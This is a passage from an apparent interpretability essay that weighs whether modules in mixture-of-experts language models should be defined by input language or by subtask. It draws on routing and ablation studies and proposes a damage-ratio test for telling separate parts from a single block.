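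Deciding between the two criteria requires prompts whose questions and answers are in different languages, such as French questions that require English answers and English questions that require French ones. If the same group of parts were necessary for both reading and writing French, the input-domain criterion would have identified a unit that the subtask criterion splits needlessly. If removing one group impaired only the understanding of French questions, and removing another impaired only the writing of French answers, "French" would label two modules. Chen and colleagues' results for early and late experts favour separate modules, but each of their questions was in the same language as its answer.

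### Partial sharing and the lead of English

Premise 3 can also be challenged, because sharing between languages is incomplete and uneven. Bandarkar and colleagues measured each language's routing mainly against English. The curves were similar but slightly flatter with Chinese or French as the reference, and flatter still with languages that have little training text. The shared region therefore seems to be centred on English and other well-represented languages. Routing for Bambara, which the models handle very poorly, stayed far from English routing even in the middle layers, so the models seem to use the shared region much less for Bambara.

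English also seems to have more experts available. Bandarkar and colleagues compared the experts selected for 500 random pairs of tokens in each sentence. In most layers, the paired tokens shared more experts in non-English sentences than in English ones, and the difference was largest near the output. They suggest that load balancing during training spreads the plentiful English text over many experts, which leaves other languages with a narrower selection.

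This doesn't necessarily undermine the argument. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that English text uses 60 experts in a middle layer and French text uses 20 of the same 60. English uses every expert that French uses, so the layer has no French module, even though the usual overlap ratio of 20/60 ≈ 0.33 looks like weak sharing. The other 40 experts would form an English module by the input-domain criterion. Whether that module is real depends on what happens when we remove it. In Qwen3, removing the experts used mainly for English made almost no difference at any depth.

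The argument requires only that subtasks be a better guide than languages to which parts work together, even if the sharing is incomplete. In the DeepSeek model that Deng and colleagues studied, the experts most characteristic of mathematics overlapped far more between languages than the experts for different tasks in English overlapped with each other. The evidence is less favourable for factual knowledge, where Premise 3 is at best half true. In von Rad and colleagues' small bilingual models, the neurons for a fact in one language mattered between about a tenth and just over half as much in the other.

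The premise may fail altogether for Bambara, but that wouldn't count as a success for the input-domain criterion. High routing divergence shows that Bambara text relies more on other experts, not that those experts process it well. The premise should therefore apply only to languages that a model handles reasonably well.

Researchers could test how much this objection matters by finding the parts needed for an operation in one language, removing them, and testing the same operation in the other language. They would do this in both directions, separately at each depth. Large effects in both directions would support premise 3. If removing the parts found with English prompts disrupted the operation in Swahili, but removing those found with Swahili prompts hardly affected it in English, Swahili would rely on a larger English system that has backups. If neither removal affected the other language,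 the languages would have separate modules and the premise would be wrong.

### A module for Arabic

Command A+ more directly challenges the view that the input-domain criterion is wrong about modules, because applying the criterion identified a group of experts that passed a strict test for being an Arabic module.

The criterion claims both that parts recruited by the same domain form a module and that the parts of any module share a domain. The Arabic experts are an example of the first claim, so they can't remove the potential counterexample that the shared middle layers present to the second. They aren't strong support for the first claim either, because Salomone and colleagues chose five other groups in the same way and none passed the strict test. Weaknesses in that test could have hidden real modules, but modules that nobody has found are hardly evidence for the criterion.

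Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because a router can easily recognise its distinctive script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and code require computations that other tasks also use. On this view, the input-domain criterion works for surface properties of the text but not for what the model does with the text, which is close to the weak conclusion. But they admit that, with only one successful group, they can't say why Arabic is special.

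Script may not be the whole reason. Bandarkar and colleagues compared languages in other models and found that standard Arabic and Arabic in Latin letters had much more similar routing than unrelated pairs such as Bengali and French, even in the middle layers. All the texts were translations of the same sentences, so differences in content can't explain this. Some routing in the middle layers therefore seems to depend on the language itself, although similar routing doesn't show that Arabic has its own experts there.

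The test covered all depths at once, so the Arabic module may also lie entirely outside the middle layers. Researchers could check this by choosing the experts separately in each layer and removing only those in the middle. If the damage to Arabic remained large and selective, premise 3 would fail for Arabic, and even the weak conclusion would need an exception. If the damage appeared only after removals near the input or output, the Arabic module would fit the weak conclusion. Testing the model on Persian, which uses a form of the Arabic script, and on romanised Arabic would show whether "Arabic" is the right name for the module.

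### Entangled capabilities

The argument also assumes that the subtask criterion succeeds where the input-domain criterion fails, but the middle layers may have no clean parts of any kind. If so, premise 5 would be false, and the input-domain criterion would give the correct result by drawing no boundaries there.

Command A+ gives some reason to suspect this. Removing its mathematics experts also lowered accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. When Salomone and colleagues measured the probability of the correct solutions instead of accuracy, the same experts looked more selective, perhaps because that measure requires less reasoning. When they removed up to 32 of the experts used most across all kinds of text, accuracy on the general test fell gradually, by only about 11 percentage points. This suggests that the model has a lot of redundancy, and that a part it uses for every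 language may not be necessary for all of them.

Work on much smaller networks suggests that we should expect entanglement. Béna and Goodman connected two sub-networks of 100 neurons and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The whole network had to output one digit or the other, depending on whether the two had the same parity. Each sub-network needed to send the other only the parity of its own digit, so the task was easy to divide between them. Yet by two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the sub-networks remained. The parts of a language model communicate through a far wider channel, a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

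However, the failure of the mathematics experts is weak evidence against the subtask criterion. Salomone and colleagues grouped experts by how much more the router used them on one kind of text than on other text, which is the input-domain criterion. "Mathematics" is also too broad to be a subtask. If solving a word problem requires reading carefully, keeping track of quantities and drawing inferences, removing the parts for these steps should harm general reasoning too. Herbst and colleagues found experts with much narrower roles, such as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the output and found about ten times as much damage to tasks in the same broad area as to tasks in other areas, a difference that one undivided block would not produce.

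The evidence for the subtask criterion in the middle layers is still limited. Arora and colleagues found no neuron that represents "antonym" on every prompt, the Haiku graphs leave out the step that turns "small" into "large", and Shilov and colleagues found compact groups of neurons for only about a tenth of prompts. Different clustering methods also group the units differently. Premise 5 is therefore reasonably well supported for a few operations but unproven for most of what the middle layers do.

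A simple calculation can distinguish separate parts from a single block. In a block, the damage from removing a group of parts should depend only on how important the group is in general and how fragile the tested task is:

D(g, t) ≈ s(g) · v(t)

Here D(g, t) is the damage to task t from removing group g, s(g) is the group's general importance and v(t) is the task's fragility. For two groups A and B, selected for tasks a and b respectively, we can then compute the ratio

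R = D(A, a) · D(B, b) / (D(A, b) · D(B, a))

If two groups belong to a single block, the importance and fragility terms cancel, so R is about 1. Suppose removing group A lowers accuracy by 6 points on antonyms and 3 on addition, while removing group B lowers accuracy by 4 and 2. Then R = (6 × 2)/(3 × 4) = 1, and group A's larger effect on antonyms only reflects that antonyms are more fragile. If the losses were 6 and 1 for group A and 1 and 4 for group B, R would be 24, and the two groups would have clearly different functions.

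The published increases in prediction error for Command A+'s mathematics and code experts imply a ratio of at least 13, so the two groups are not interchangeable, even though neither passed the strict test. The ratio is imprecise because removing either group affected the other's task about as little as removing random experts did. It also covers all depths, so it is weak evidence about the middle layers in particular.

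The decisive test would use only middle-layer parts and narrow operations, with prompts in several languages. If R stayed near 1 for every pair of operations and every grouping of the parts, the middle layers would be a single block and the case would not count against the input-domain criterion. If R were high for groups selected by operation and near 1 for groups selected by language, the middle layers would contain modules that a division by language misses. The researchers should also try combinations of neurons as the parts, because functions that look entangled in single neurons can separate after a rotation.
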